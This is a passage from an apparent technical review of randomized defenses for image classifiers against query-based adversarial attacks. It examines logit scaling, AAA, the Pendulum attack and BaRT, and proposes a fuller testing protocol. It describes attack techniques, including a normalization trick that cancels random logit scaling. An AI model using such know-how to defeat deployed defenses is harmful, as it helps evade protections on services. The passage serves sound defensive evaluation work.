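| With random rotations | 54.4% | 25.6% | 15.6% |

The best transformation beat noise by 0.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 9.4 on ImageNet and 1.6 on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gain amounts to nine images out of 1,000 and the Tiny ImageNet gain to eight out of 500, so either could be due to chance. The ImageNet gain is much too large to be due to chance.

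Part of the protection comes from the decision rule. The transformation defenses took a majority vote over ten draws, while the noise defense added up logits. In a separate CIFAR-10 test where the attacker averaged 50 queries, random crops had 48.4% accuracy with voting but 26.4% with a single draw, below the 36.1% of the network with no random defense. With one draw per label, chance errors accumulate over the attack's 10,000 checks, as they do when someone keeps resubmitting the same image.

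Ali and colleagues also conclude that noise is "significantly vulnerable" to an attacker who averages 50 queries and that the transformations are not. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of averaging, because the tests with 50 queries used different networks from those with ten and also raised the number of draws in the defender's vote from ten to 50.

A more informative experiment compared fixed and random rotations. Accuracy was 26.6% with a constant rotation of 10 degrees, 36.1% with no rotation and 49.8% with random rotations. The benefit therefore comes from the unpredictability, which attackers try to cancel by averaging over queries. Ali and colleagues say that averaging more than 500 queries might lower accuracy further, but they leave this and transfer attacks to future work. Gao and colleagues had already beaten random rotation with a gradient-based attack on a network without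 adversarial training.

### Randomizing the scores instead of the image

Unlike BaRT, which transforms the image, some defenses against query-based attacks randomize the model's output. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by one random positive number s, with a new number drawn for each query. This preserves the ranking of the classes, and therefore clean accuracy, but makes the confidence scores less reliable.

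The defense exploits the fact that Square stores its best result. Say the true logit margin is 3 and s can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1,000. If one query draws s = 5, the attack records a margin of 15. A later query with s = 500 then needs a true margin below 0.03 to look like an improvement. From then on, the attack makes little progress unless a single change flips the label. In one test, the attack's success rate was 44.5% after both 1,000 and 5,000 queries.

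The next table shows how much averaging restores the attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Without any defense, the Square attack succeeded every time.

| Attack success | No averaging | 10 repeats | 25 repeats | 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 10 | 59.9% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |
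| Noise added to the image | 79.0% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 84.9% |

The figures come from three experiments on different samples of images, so gaps of a few points mean little. Averaging ten answers per step didn't help at this query limit, because it left the attack only a tenth as many steps. When it averaged 100 answers per step, the attack regained about half of what it had lost to the wider scaling range and a third of what it had lost to the narrower one. This left only 100 steps, so a higher query limit might restore more.

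The curves from Dashtbani and colleagues' tests without averaging are flat because the attack stalled. The table shows that the same number of queries, used differently, fooled the network on far more images. Dashtbani and colleagues instead attribute the flat curves to "genuine robustness", since doubling the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries added only about two points.

Averaging may not even be the right attack. In the stated threat model, the service returns the scaled logits, and every logit in one answer has the same multiplier. An attacker can therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and lowest logits:

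$$\frac{s z_y - s z_c}{s z_{\max} - s z_{\min}} = \frac{z_y - z_c}{z_{\max}-z_{\min}},$$

where y is the correct class and c its closest rival. The random number cancels after a single query, and the ratio still reaches zero exactly where the label changes. If the service returns probabilities, differences between their logarithms allow the same trick, unless rounding has turned them into zeros and ones. Dashtbani and colleagues report only averaging as an adaptive attack on their defense, so its resistance to this simpler one is unknown.

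### The Pendulum attack

Averaging does not help against a defense that gives the same misleading answer every time, such as Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022. AAA adjusts the scores so that the loss rises and falls like a sine wave as the attacker approaches the decision boundary. An attack that only accepts steps that lower the loss gets stuck.

Dashtbani and colleagues designed the Pendulum attack to escape from these traps. After a set number of failed attempts to lower the loss, the attacker starts accepting changes that raise it. After the same number of failed attempts to raise it, the attacker switches back. With this number set to ten, success against AAA rose from 45.8% to 81.4%, while the average number of queries per successful attack rose from 115 to 2,946. A test that stopped at 1,000 queries would have missed much of the improvement.

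*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) stopped its attacks at 1,000 queries. It compared AAA and logit scaling with its own deterministic defense, which computes false scores that point the attacker in a wrong direction. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, averaging ten queries succeeded on 36.2% of images against logit scaling, and Pendulum on 23.6%. Pendulum did better against AAA, succeeding on 40.5% of images compared with 21.9% for averaging.

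Javeri and colleagues report a worst-case attack success rate of 30.1% against their own defense, from Pendulum. A worst case has to include plain Square too, which succeeded on 33.8% of images with the same network in their main results. The adaptive attacks were weaker than plain Square, probably because repeating a query to a deterministic defense wastes nine queries out of ten, and Pendulum spends some of its queries on steps away from its goal.

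### Running a query test

An evaluation of a random defense against queries should settle these points:

- **What a query returns.** Report separate results for scores and for labels alone. If the service votes or averages over ten draws internally, each answer already contains that averaging, and the attacker should receive the same answer as any other user.
- **What counts towards the limit.** Count every query for an image, including repeats, failed attempts, and checks of whether the attack has succeeded. For a transfer attack, report the queries that trained the substitute separately, because they serve many images.
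- **How the attacker spends the limit.** At each limit, compare no averaging with 10, 100 and more repeats. Also let the attacker measure the stored image again, reverse direction, and use any pattern in the scores that cancels the randomness.
- **When an attack has succeeded.** Let the attack continue after the first error, then test the saved image on fresh draws. When Ali and colleagues did this, accuracy with random crops on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.5% to 62.8%, which suggests that some of the earlier successes were accidents.
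- **Whether the attacker needs queries at all.** Include transfer attacks from several networks, among them a copy of the defended network without its random part, if the public could obtain one.

The result should be a curve of success against total queries, up to a limit well beyond what the service plans to allow.

### What resistance to queries can show

A paper can fairly claim that a defense protects against limited queries if it states the limit, the output the attacker sees and the attacks that failed. This protection is useful to a provider who can enforce the limit across accounts and keep the network private. In the logit-scaling tests, the Square attack needed 115 queries on average to fool the undefended CIFAR-10 network, so a defense that raises this to thousands gives the provider time to notice the attack. The argument that a defense helps by making attacks take more work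 is also stronger here than it was for BaRT, because a provider can limit queries but not the attacker's own computing.

The same result doesn't measure white-box robustness. Logit scaling never changes a label, so every adversarial example for the undefended network also fools the defended one. White-box robustness is therefore unchanged, even though Square's success fell from 100% to 43%. Dashtbani and colleagues accordingly describe the defense as mainly for use against score-based attackers.

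Random image transformations do change labels, so the proof doesn't carry over to them, but the same mistake is possible. Square added almost nothing to AutoAttack on the tuned Imagenette defense, which a better gradient attack then broke. Square also failed against the randomly chosen networks of Boytsov and colleagues, although transferred examples fooled them easily. We can draw a conclusion about white-box robustness only when a query attack succeeds. A white-box attacker can send queries too, so a successful query attack also lowers the upper bound on white-box robust accuracy.
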